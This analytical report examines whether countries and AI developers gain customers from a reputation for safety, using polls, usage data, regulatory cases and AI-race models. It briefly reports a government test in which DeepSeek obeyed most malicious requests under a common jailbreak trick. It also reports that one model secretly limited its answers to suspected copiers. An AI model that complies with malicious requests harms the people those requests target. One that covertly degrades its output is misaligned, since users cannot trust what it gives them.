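Singapore's national AI strategy describes international work on AI governance as important for its "position as a trusted hub". Yang starts from this phrase in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* and thinks Singapore can act as an intermediary between China and the West. In May 2025, more than a hundred experts from around the world helped write the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. They compared AI to aviation, where competing manufacturers share safety information. The list leaves out policy, which made agreement easier, but Yang argues that technical research cannot avoid political questions about what counts as safe.

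Singapore has no general AI law, and its testing schemes, such as AI Verify, are mostly voluntary. They are partly meant to attract testing companies. One of these, AIDX, keeps about 10,000 test cases on subjects such as threatening content, cultural bias and privacy, and scores an AI system's answers from 1 to 5, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. AIDX's founder pointed out that a safe model does not guarantee that a service built on it is safe. Testing the service suits a small country, because most local companies build on foreign models, and a local tester can check their services without the foreign developer's help.

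A country can be a trusted place to do business without having trusted AI products. A bank may choose Singapore for its courts and regulators, then run an American or Chinese model there. Singapore would gain jobs and investment, but the developer would have no additional reason to make the model safer unless the bank insisted.

Japan makes a similar promise but compels companies even less. In December 2025 its cabinet adopted a plan for national revival through "trustworthy AI". Japan's AI law, passed earlier that year, lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but includes no fines. Japan has had more influence through diplomacy. It started the Hiroshima AI Process when it chaired the G7. There is little evidence so far on whether any of this has helped Japanese developers sell AI abroad.

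### South Korea's export debate

South Korea's binding law on large-scale risks took effect in January 2026. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. A fine that small would hardly worry a large developer, and foreign buyers have little reason to believe the law has changed how large developers behave.

In October 2026 the *Electronic Times* held a round table on how Korean AI could speed up safely. Participants argued that Korea should treat safety and trust as a way to stand out in world markets rather than as a regulatory burden, an approach the newspaper called "moral leadership" (정, 2026, in *“한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야”…안전·신뢰를 수출 경쟁력으로*). The panel included a science ministry official, two professors, an executive from the model developer Upstage and the chief executive of Selectstar.

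Selectstar tests AI services for other companies. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* describes its work and that of the national AI Safety Institute, which is building an official evaluation system. Because Selectstar sells tests, it will naturally favour a strategy built on testing. It would be stronger evidence for the strategy if Upstage began to advertise its test results and won foreign contracts with them.

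The government's proposed budget suggests that safety is not yet a major part of its export strategy. For 2027, the science ministry plans to spend 6.149 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and 27.4 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024. 박 (2026) reported these figures in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, using ministry data that Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, obtained.

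Lee's criticism came from within the governing party. The ratio exaggerates the neglect of safety, because computer chips cost far more than safety tests, and a single project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. Spending on safety rose by 36 per cent, but spending on performance and infrastructure rose by 116 per cent, which suggests that the government expects to win foreign customers mainly with more capable AI.

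### American exports and the Anthropic order

The United States wants other countries to buy a complete set of American technology, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a programme to promote these exports. In *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, the consultancy American Global Strategies argues that this technology must be competitive and "trusted" enough for foreign governments and firms to choose it over China's. It recommends light regulation because it thinks heavy rules would help Chinese competitors. Matheny, by contrast, had told Congress that American industries had earned trust through government standards.

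Many foreign customers worry more about whether the US government will let them keep using the AI they have bought. In June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide. Two days before the order, the company had apologised for Fable 5 secretly limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy its technology.

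Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that such erratic decisions damage the credibility of American AI abroad. He thinks allies will not adopt a model if its developer can secretly weaken it or the US government can cut it off without warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

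Ferren's evidence is mostly diplomatic, and a warning from Carney is weaker evidence of lost business than a cancelled contract would be. Many customers have few alternatives as good as the American models. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. Still, the complaint is plausible, because a hospital that builds its records system on a model needs to know that the model will still be available next month.

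The order also shows how one kind of trustworthiness can undermine another. The administration acted partly because unauthorised people had reportedly gained access to restricted models and because users could sometimes get around the safeguards in public ones. Keeping a dangerous capability away from attackers may well prevent external harm, but to a Canadian customer the same decision is proof of foreign control. Ferren proposes making such decisions openly and consistently, with allies' access in mind. A published test could help, because a developer would know what to fix and its customers would have some warning.

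### Chinese rules at home and cheap models abroad

China's leaders also describe safety as a condition for progress. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI without safety controls to a fast car with unreliable brakes. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he stressed that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected new rules to slow its development (정, 2026, in *美·中 AI 규제 온도차…트럼프 '현상유지' 시진핑 '인간통제'*).

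China has binding rules to support this message, several of which Yang describes. Measures from 2023 make AI providers responsible for what their systems generate, and others from 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. In December 2025 the internet regulator proposed that a human take over when a user of a humanlike chatbot mentions suicide. Some of these protections go further than American federal law. But the 2023 measures also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Yang doubts that Western democracies would accept such a framework as a basis for their own.

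The 2023 measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they guarantee nothing to a company in Kenya that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. American Global Strategies, which has an interest in presenting China as a strong competitor, attributes the spread of these models to their low cost and accessibility. Its explanation suggests that Chinese developers can gain foreign users without first convincing them that the models are trustworthy.

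### Influence without a leading developer

A reputation for good AI governance does not necessarily give a country influence over the companies that build the most advanced models. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) argues that only countries with surplus technical ability or capital can spread their AI or their governance frameworks abroad, and that most others have to concentrate on managing their dependence on foreign suppliers.

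A large market can give a government influence over AI developers. The EU lags behind in advanced AI, yet most leading American developers have signed its code of practice because they want to sell there. Small countries that rely on their image may have less influence. Singapore can bring American and Chinese researchers together, and Britain can offer skilled testers, but a developer can ignore a research agenda or decline a test. These countries have the most influence when they offer something the developer wants, such as help finding a dangerous flaw before its customers do.

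Aviation, the model used by the experts in Singapore, shows what a country without a manufacturer can do when it also has legal power. Singapore builds no large airliners, but it was among the countries that banned the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did. The American regulator cited new evidence from the crash site for its own ban, so the foreign bans may not have been decisive, but they had already made the aircraft unusable on many routes.

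Blocking an AI model would be harder than blocking an aircraft. An airline can fly a different aircraft, but a country that blocks the best available model puts its own companies at a disadvantage, and some of their staff would find a way to use it anyway. A group of countries could start by agreeing to buy AI for public hospitals and government offices only from developers that had passed the same independent test. Developers that refused the test would risk losing sales, and the countries wouldn't have to block the model for their citizens.

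## Whether AI buyers reward a country's reputation for safety

People do not generally buy AI from the places they most trust to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (October 2025) found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent of adults trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Yet American developers still take most of the money that American businesses spend on AI, and Chinese models have gained users faster than anyone else's.

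### What people say they trust

Europe's lead in trust is smaller in the foreign markets where it would have to sell its AI. A median of 54 per cent trusted the EU in the nine member countries Pew surveyed, compared with 48 per cent in the other countries. In Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, more people trusted than distrusted each of the three powers, so buyers there have little reason to choose one country's AI over another's on the basis of trust.

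Trust also depended heavily on whether people liked the country. Among Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57 per cent trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55 and 21 per cent. Few of these people had probably compared the countries' AI laws, so a government that tightens its rules may gain little trust abroad, and could easily lose more trust because of a war or a tariff.

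The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries on their trust in AI models and released the results in June 2026. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most, then Japan's, with America's just behind. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives net scores (the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them) of +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, which ranked tenth.

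The same people rated China highly on capability. Politico's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that respondents in 11 of the 15 countries saw China as the leader. The Next Web describes clear majorities in all 11, but the Chamber of Commerce gives the figure for Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40%", so in some countries China may have been the most common answer without reaching a majority.

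Japan ranks first even though its AI law has no fines, which doesn't fit the idea that strict rules earn trust. Its reputation in AI may come from decades of making reliable cars and electronics. If so, a reputation can carry over from one industry to another, but a government can't create one quickly by passing an AI law. Buyers' preference for models from their own country also limits how much a strict regulator can help exports. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that 81 per cent of people in Singapore trust their government to regulate AI, against an average of 54 per cent across the countries surveyed. That trust may help a company selling in Singapore, but it is weak evidence of how buyers in Jakarta would choose.

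In the Public First poll, 19 per cent of respondents outside the United States said they did not trust American models, but most of that group were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

Trust in a single American product varies widely between countries. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives net trust scores for ChatGPT from the polling company Morning Consult, ranging from 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India to 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Nigerians and Canadians use much the same software, so its safety can't explain the gap. People also distinguish between American companies. In the year to April 2026, ChatGPT's score in Australia fell by 6.5 points while that of Google's Gemini rose by 3.2. If trust depended only on national reputation, the two scores would have moved together.

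### The same AI with a different flag

Polls about real products mix the effect of nationality with the effects of quality, price and familiarity. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) avoided this by varying only the AI's stated origin. In the experiment, 403 American adults read about a new chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. They rated how much they trusted it, then debated it for three rounds on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Both chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed.

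The Chinese label lowered what the researchers call human-like trust, the belief that an AI means well and has integrity. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The label made no difference to trust in the AI's competence and no clear difference to how far people changed their minds. On average, participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale.

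Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Americans with a defensive pride in their country did not react most strongly against the Chinese chatbot, which suggests that such pride did not cause the lower trust. Participants may have suspected the Chinese government's influence or felt less warmth towards a foreign product. Either way, the lower trust had little effect once the conversation began. The experiment is a limited guide to purchasing because participants couldn't choose a chatbot and paid nothing for it.

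A preference for domestic AI can also be a judgement about competence. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) found in four studies that consumers were more willing to use content from a domestic AI than from a foreign one when the content concerned their own country. They had no preference when it concerned foreign countries, although ordinary patriotism should have favoured the domestic AI there too. They believed that a domestic AI understood domestic matters better, and its advantage shrank when efforts had been made to adapt a foreign AI to the local market.

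Hostility between countries can still lower opinion of a foreign AI. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* reports that messages presenting technology as a national threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. In another of its experiments, people judged an identical model partly by whether it was attributed to their home country, a rival power or an international open-source community. A country's reputation can therefore suffer because of a diplomatic dispute, regardless of how carefully its developers work.

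The closest support for Matheny's theory comes from China. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 Chinese people who used both domestic and foreign AI. DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT in emotional trust and perceived competence was greater among those with more confidence in their country's institutions. Trust in a regulator may therefore extend to the products it oversees. But the sample was mostly young, the two products differ in many ways, and all the users were judging their own institutions, not a foreign country's.

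People can also want safety from different governments at different times. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 AI users in Shanghai for *Which AI do you trust?* in Melbourne Asia Review, and 17 strongly preferred Chinese tools. One office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she would know where to complain if something went wrong. A graduate student used DeepSeek for a similar reason, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. Twenty interviews can't show how common this is, but the student's choice makes sense, and no single country's reputation for safety could have satisfied her.

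Participants in these studies were never told that one country tested its AI more strictly than another. The studies measured reactions to nationality, which is only part of a country's reputation for safety. In a direct test, researchers would describe the same model as having passed different countries' safety rules and have people decide whether to buy it with their own money.

### Low trust, heavy use

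Of the three powers' AI models, China's are the least trusted, yet businesses have adopted them quickly. The most detailed figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of AI models. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Quartz (2026) reported that American companies on OpenRouter sent 4.5 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 the share was above 30 per cent every week, and by July it was about 60 per cent, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

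Chinese models have kept their lead among OpenRouter's customers worldwide. In the week to 22 November 2026, they handled about 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

The whole market has moved less than these figures suggest, because OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately independent developers and token counts are a poor measure of spending. OpenRouter's analyst told reporters that open Chinese models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. If they cost 80 per cent less, a 60 per cent share of tokens would bring in only 23 per cent of the revenue.

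However, Fortune (2026), using spending data from the business payments company Ramp, found that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American companies' AI purchases. Of the businesses that spent money on AI in July, 6.1 per cent paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January.

Europe has the opposite problem from China. Its regulators come first in Pew's survey, but its share of open models has collapsed. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts new models made by adapting an existing open one. In January 2024, 58 per cent of these started from a European model, but by February 2026 only 4 per cent did. China's share rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent. Anyone can download open models, usually for free, so even a small preference for European AI should have been easy to act on.

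Ignorance of who made the models is an unlikely explanation, because AI researchers usually know this and have made the same choice. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in scientific papers that relied on a single family of models. However, researchers may worry less than a bank about what a model does with confidential data, since they often have none to give it.

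A poor result in a safety test did not stop the growth either. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. This gave buyers who cared a great deal about preventing misuse a clear reason to hesitate, but American companies' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose severalfold over the next ten months. The centre had a political interest in the result, and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

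### What governments feared about DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek soon after its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked it for failing to explain properly what it did with personal data. Taiwan barred its public agencies from using it because information could leak to China. Australia removed it from government devices, citing an unacceptable security risk. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended for about two months, and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The Czech government banned it from public administration in July 2025, out of concern that the Chinese state could obtain the data.

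These decisions were mostly about privacy and foreign control. The risk that DeepSeek might help someone plan an attack was not the reason for the bans, although the American test suggests it would do so more readily. The strictness of China's AI rules also had little to do with the bans.

A company can avoid much of the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers or an American provider's, so its data need not reach China. Airbnb told CNBC that its use of Chinese open-weight models was limited and went only through "U.S.-based, certified providers", according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. The consultancy observes that companies seem willing to use Chinese technology but reluctant to be seen using it.

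In this arrangement, Airbnb relies on an American company to protect the data and a Chinese one to supply the model, whereas a national reputation would normally cover both. Any premium for trust goes to the American host, which may have done no safety work on the model. Hosting also leaves some risks in place, since a model can have political bias or a hidden flaw wherever it runs.

Buyers who want control over their data can have reason to choose a model from a less trusted country. Fortune reports that businesses like open-weight models partly because they can be surer that nobody will use their data to train a competing product. A cautious company might therefore run a Chinese model on its own servers to handle its most sensitive documents rather than send them to an American developer, and this may well be safer for privacy.

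Some Chinese businesses have held back from using foreign AI to keep their data at home. Professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University studied more than 28,000 exchanges between listed Chinese companies and their investors from January 2022 to June 2025. According to CUHK Business School's *When data security drives AI preference*, many companies hesitated over ChatGPT, then adopted AI quickly once DeepSeek appeared. DeepSeek was much cheaper, but the researchers concluded that cost was not the reason. The companies most reluctant to use foreign AI were those whose annual reports suggested their data was especially valuable. They limited foreign models to less risky work, such as translation and customer service.

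These companies accepted slightly weaker models in exchange for security. Investors seem to have approved, because share prices rose when companies in strategic industries announced that they had adopted domestic AI, and stayed flat or did worse when they chose foreign AI. But the law explains some of this preference. Chinese rules restrict sending important data abroad, so a company that chose DeepSeek may have been avoiding a fine. OpenAI had also withdrawn from China in 2024, which gave buyers good reason to doubt that an American supplier would still be there the following year.

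### Anthropic, and whether safety sells

Anthropic has built its public image around safety, and it is one of the two companies that dominate American businesses' spending on AI. That makes it the most obvious candidate for earning a safety premium, but businesses may also be choosing it because its product is the best.

Much of the evidence suggests that customers choose Anthropic for the quality of its product. They mainly use its models to write software, and they can check for themselves whether that software works. Tunguz (2025), an investor who analysed OpenRouter's data, found that programming made up 60 per cent of Anthropic's usage there. In June 2026, Anthropic held eight of the top ten places in a public ranking of AI models that build websites, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. A developer with no interest in safety would probably have chosen Anthropic too.

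Customers give similar reasons. Jon Gordner, who runs a start-up making tools for programmers, told NPR that saving a few dollars on a cheaper Chinese model was not worth two or three weeks of fixing its mistakes. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that Gordner stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI partly because they heavily discounted their subscriptions, and that he expected to look at Chinese models when the discounts ended. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported that another start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months. If Lindy had been paying Anthropic extra for safety, it stopped as soon as a cheaper model was good enough.

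Reliability complicates the comparison because a model that follows instructions, admits when it is unsure and doesn't delete the wrong files is both safer and more useful. Gordner may be paying for some of the work that Anthropic does to improve safety. That would be good for safety, but only for the part that customers notice.

A better test is what customers do when a cheaper model performs about as well. In June 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which came within one percentage point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost. Claude and ChatGPT still remained the most used models on LaunchLemonade, a platform for regulated industries, though GLM-5.2 had entered its top five. Their lead might reflect customers' willingness to pay more for safety. It might also reflect better performance on harder work, existing contracts,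 or compliance officers' reluctance to justify a Chinese model to a regulator.

The wider public can't be rewarding Anthropic much for its caution, because most people have no opinion about whether to trust the company. Laughlin reports that this was true of 73 per cent of American adults in March and April 2026. Anthropic's net trust had risen by 1.4 points in a year, compared with 6 points for Gemini, whose maker does not present itself mainly as a safety company.

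### Scandals at xAI and Character.AI

Another way to look for a safety premium is to check whether companies with bad safety records lose customers. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and in some cases children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several other countries opened investigations.

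xAI's net trust among Americans fell by 5.5 points in the year to April 2026, the largest fall among the ten AI brands in Laughlin's report. Perplexity fell by 5.4 points and Meta AI by 5 without a comparable scandal, so the images may account for little of the drop. The survey also asked about xAI, which 80 per cent of people had no opinion of, rather than about Grok, which is probably better known.

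Lower trust need not mean lower use. Across the industry, the share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31 per cent in May 2024 to 49 per cent in April 2026, while trust peaked in October 2025 and then fell. Some of Grok's customers also had little contact with the problem. By Tunguz's figures, programming made up 45 per cent of xAI's usage on OpenRouter before the scandal, and a programmer might dislike the images without finding Grok's code any worse. The images mostly harmed people who were not Grok's customers, and external harm of this kind gives buyers little selfish reason to leave.

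Character.AI's failures harmed its own users. The company ran chatbots that played characters and companions, and families sued it over the deaths of children who had used them. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. The company was once valued at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported, and a buyer won its platform at auction in December with a bid of just over $32 million.

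Trust in the Character.AI brand had fallen by only 2.5 points in the year to April, about as much as trust in OpenAI, so a mass revolt by customers probably did not cause the collapse. Lawsuits cost money, and shutting out teenagers lost the company part of its audience, though it may have had other financial problems too. Parents and courts probably put more pressure on it than its users did. If so, the case supports liability more than reputation as a way to make AI safer.

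### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments buy a great deal of AI and could create demand for safety through their contracts, as Nguyen expects. In 2026 the US Department of Defense instead punished a supplier for insisting on limits on how its AI was used. Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use Claude, but its contracts ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which is based on the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January to require suppliers to accept any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused.

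On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. By then OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said preserved similar limits. A supplier that insists on a restriction risks losing the contract to a competitor.

The courts have so far disagreed. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

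On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had overturned decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018.

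The damage can spread beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Lawyers have advised government contractors to consider stopping all use of Anthropic's products, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor with a small defence business might drop Claude from all its offices rather than check every use.

The Pentagon also wanted a kind of safety from its suppliers, namely assurance that they could not restrict or alter their tools during an operation. Mark Carney reportedly raised a similar concern about the American ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models, though he was worried about the US government rather than the company.

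Some people seem to have approved of Anthropic's refusal. Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps at the end of February, just after the dispute became public. But downloads of a free app are weak evidence of approval, and the small rise in Anthropic's net trust by April doesn't suggest a lasting change in public opinion. It is also unclear how foreign customers saw the refusal. They might admire a company that says no to the Pentagon, or worry about relying on one that the American government is trying to punish.

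### Which buyers pay for which kind of safety

Reliability appeals to the widest range of buyers. Start-ups and programmers pay several times the price of a Chinese model for one that makes fewer mistakes, because mistakes waste their time. They can judge reliability from their own work, so they rely on the product's record and have little need to consider its country of origin.

Privacy and data location matter most to companies with valuable or legally protected data. These buyers consider a seller's country, but they usually favour their own, which helps domestic sellers and does little for exporters. Chinese companies, for example, have accepted weaker models to keep their data in China. A foreign developer can often satisfy such buyers by letting them run the model themselves or by using a local data centre, without doing any more safety testing.

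Governments are most willing to pay for AI that no one else can control. They will exclude a supplier altogether over concerns about control, as they did with DeepSeek and Anthropic, and this hurts the supplier much more than having to lower its price slightly. A country could profit from this demand by promising not to read foreign customers' data or cut off their service. The promise would have to bind the government itself. Japan's lead in the Public First poll suggests that a country people regard as harmless might have an advantage in making such a promise.

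Investors might in time reward companies for preventing rare disasters, since a disaster could wipe out the value of their shares, but they currently have trouble telling which companies do this. *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* (Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues, 2026) reports growing interest among investors but no common set of indicators for comparing AI companies. Investors who can't tell whether a developer is careful or just persuasive have little reason to pay more for its shares.

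Hardly any customers seem to pay for protection against large-scale misuse. Start-ups kept moving to Chinese models after the American test, and the governments that restricted DeepSeek gave other reasons. People do want this protection, but as citizens rather than as customers. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between pairs of proposals for governing AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Making safety the aim raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points, while leaving the rules to technology companies lowered it by about 3. The effect of safety was largest for warfare, where few respondents would ever be customers. Many respondents presumably also use whichever chatbot works best. That is consistent with their support for safety, because one person paying extra for a safer chatbot barely changes the risk of an attack, while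 a law can change what every developer has to do.

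## Whether a safety premium can outweigh the rewards of speed

Even if some customers pay more for AI they believe is safe, a developer still has to compare that premium with what it gives up by taking longer, and being first may be worth far more than the premium. Researchers have studied the rewards of being first in some detail, though mostly in models without customers.

### How racing teams give up safety

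*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

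A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had one chance in n of winning, where n is the number of teams, and if it wins it now runs a higher risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

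s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the right-hand side is above 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

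Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, because a team with little chance of winning has less to lose by taking risks. They can make it less likely when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 10 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few can have been close to winning.

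Less enmity always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce it by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A campaign to sell one country's AI as safer than another's might increase enmity if it leads governments to see a foreign success as their own loss.

More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A leader that can see every team's capability sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes little care when a rival is close. This complicates the reputation argument, because customers need evidence about a developer, and rivals may learn from the same evidence how close they are. For example, Anthropic's redactions in METR's report kept evidence from both competitors and customers.

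Racing also hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reports that, in this model, two teams that know each other's capability and have an enmity of 1 can each expect to gain one sixth. Each could expect one half if both took full precautions.

### What the premium has to exceed

Customers can be added to a race with a simple calculation, in which all the numbers are illustrative. Suppose one more unit of safety work lowers a developer's chance of winning by λ. The prize for winning is V, and customers will pay a premium of R for the extra safety. The market favours doing the work only if

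R > λV

If λ is 0.5, the premium has to exceed 50 when the prize is 100, and 500 when the prize is 1,000. A premium that would easily change how companies make an ordinary product may therefore make no difference in a race for control of a huge market.

However, the revenue from a safety premium may grow with the market, because a developer that wins more customers can charge the higher price to more people. Suppose only the winner sells anything, and a developer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If safety work lowers that chance to 45 per cent, the developer breaks even when customers pay 11 per cent more, whatever the size of the market. If the work lowers it to 25 per cent, customers have to pay double.

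A developer also has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, which could destroy its business. If a disaster would cost the developer L, and the extra safety work makes one less likely by d, the condition becomes

R + dL > λV

Suppose V is 1,000, λ is 0.5, L is 2,000 and d is 0.1. Avoiding its own losses is then worth 200 to the developer, so customers have to contribute only 300 instead of 500.

A national standard can reduce λ because it also binds domestic rivals. If it halves λ to 0.25, the premium only has to exceed 50. A premium too small to change one company's behaviour might then make a national rule worthwhile. But if the developer mostly fears foreign rivals, λ will hardly fall.

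Nobody has measured λ for a real AI developer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. On that assumption, if one of three equally advanced labs finishes six months late, its chance of winning falls from 33 to 24 per cent. For a prize worth $1 trillion, the delay reduces its expected winnings by about $92 billion. Gan chose the multiplier to make the labs in the model race at an assumed speed, so the $92 billion is only a rough guide to how large a safety premium might have to be.

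The risk of a bad reputation can deter a developer from cutting corners even if a good reputation earns no premium. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers that divide a market according to their speed, but a safe developer takes the whole market if people discover that its rival is unsafe. An unsafe developer that is 1.5 times as fast as its rival gets 60 per cent of the market while it avoids discovery, compared with 50 per cent if it had been safe. Leaving aside the cost of safety work, cutting corners becomes unprofitable once the chance of discovery exceeds one in six. If unsafe development is three times as fast, the threshold is one in three.

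These calculations cover only sales during the race, and a prize for finishing first would make cutting corners more attractive. The assumption that the guilty developer loses all its customers after a scandal also overstates the penalty for cutting corners, because many people keep using chatbots they distrust.

### More safety work without a slower race

Customers might pay for more safety work without slowing development. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab ignores the danger it causes the others and wants to reach the prize first. As a result, they finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

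The direction of Gan's result is more useful than its size, because the 75 per cent starting risk is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4 per cent.

Gan also considers what happens if every lab has to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent. The labs race harder, raising the share they devote to capability from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk falls to 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if the labs also faced a common limit on pace. Customers who reward a developer for the size of its safety team could have an effect similar to that of the safety requirement alone, because they would be paying for safety work and not for a slower pace.

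In Gan's model, one careful lab makes a limited difference. Suppose it slows to the pace that would be best for the whole group, perhaps because its customers reward it. Its rivals also slow somewhat, reducing their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three labs would bring. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' goals, so the model can't show how large a premium would persuade a lab to slow down.

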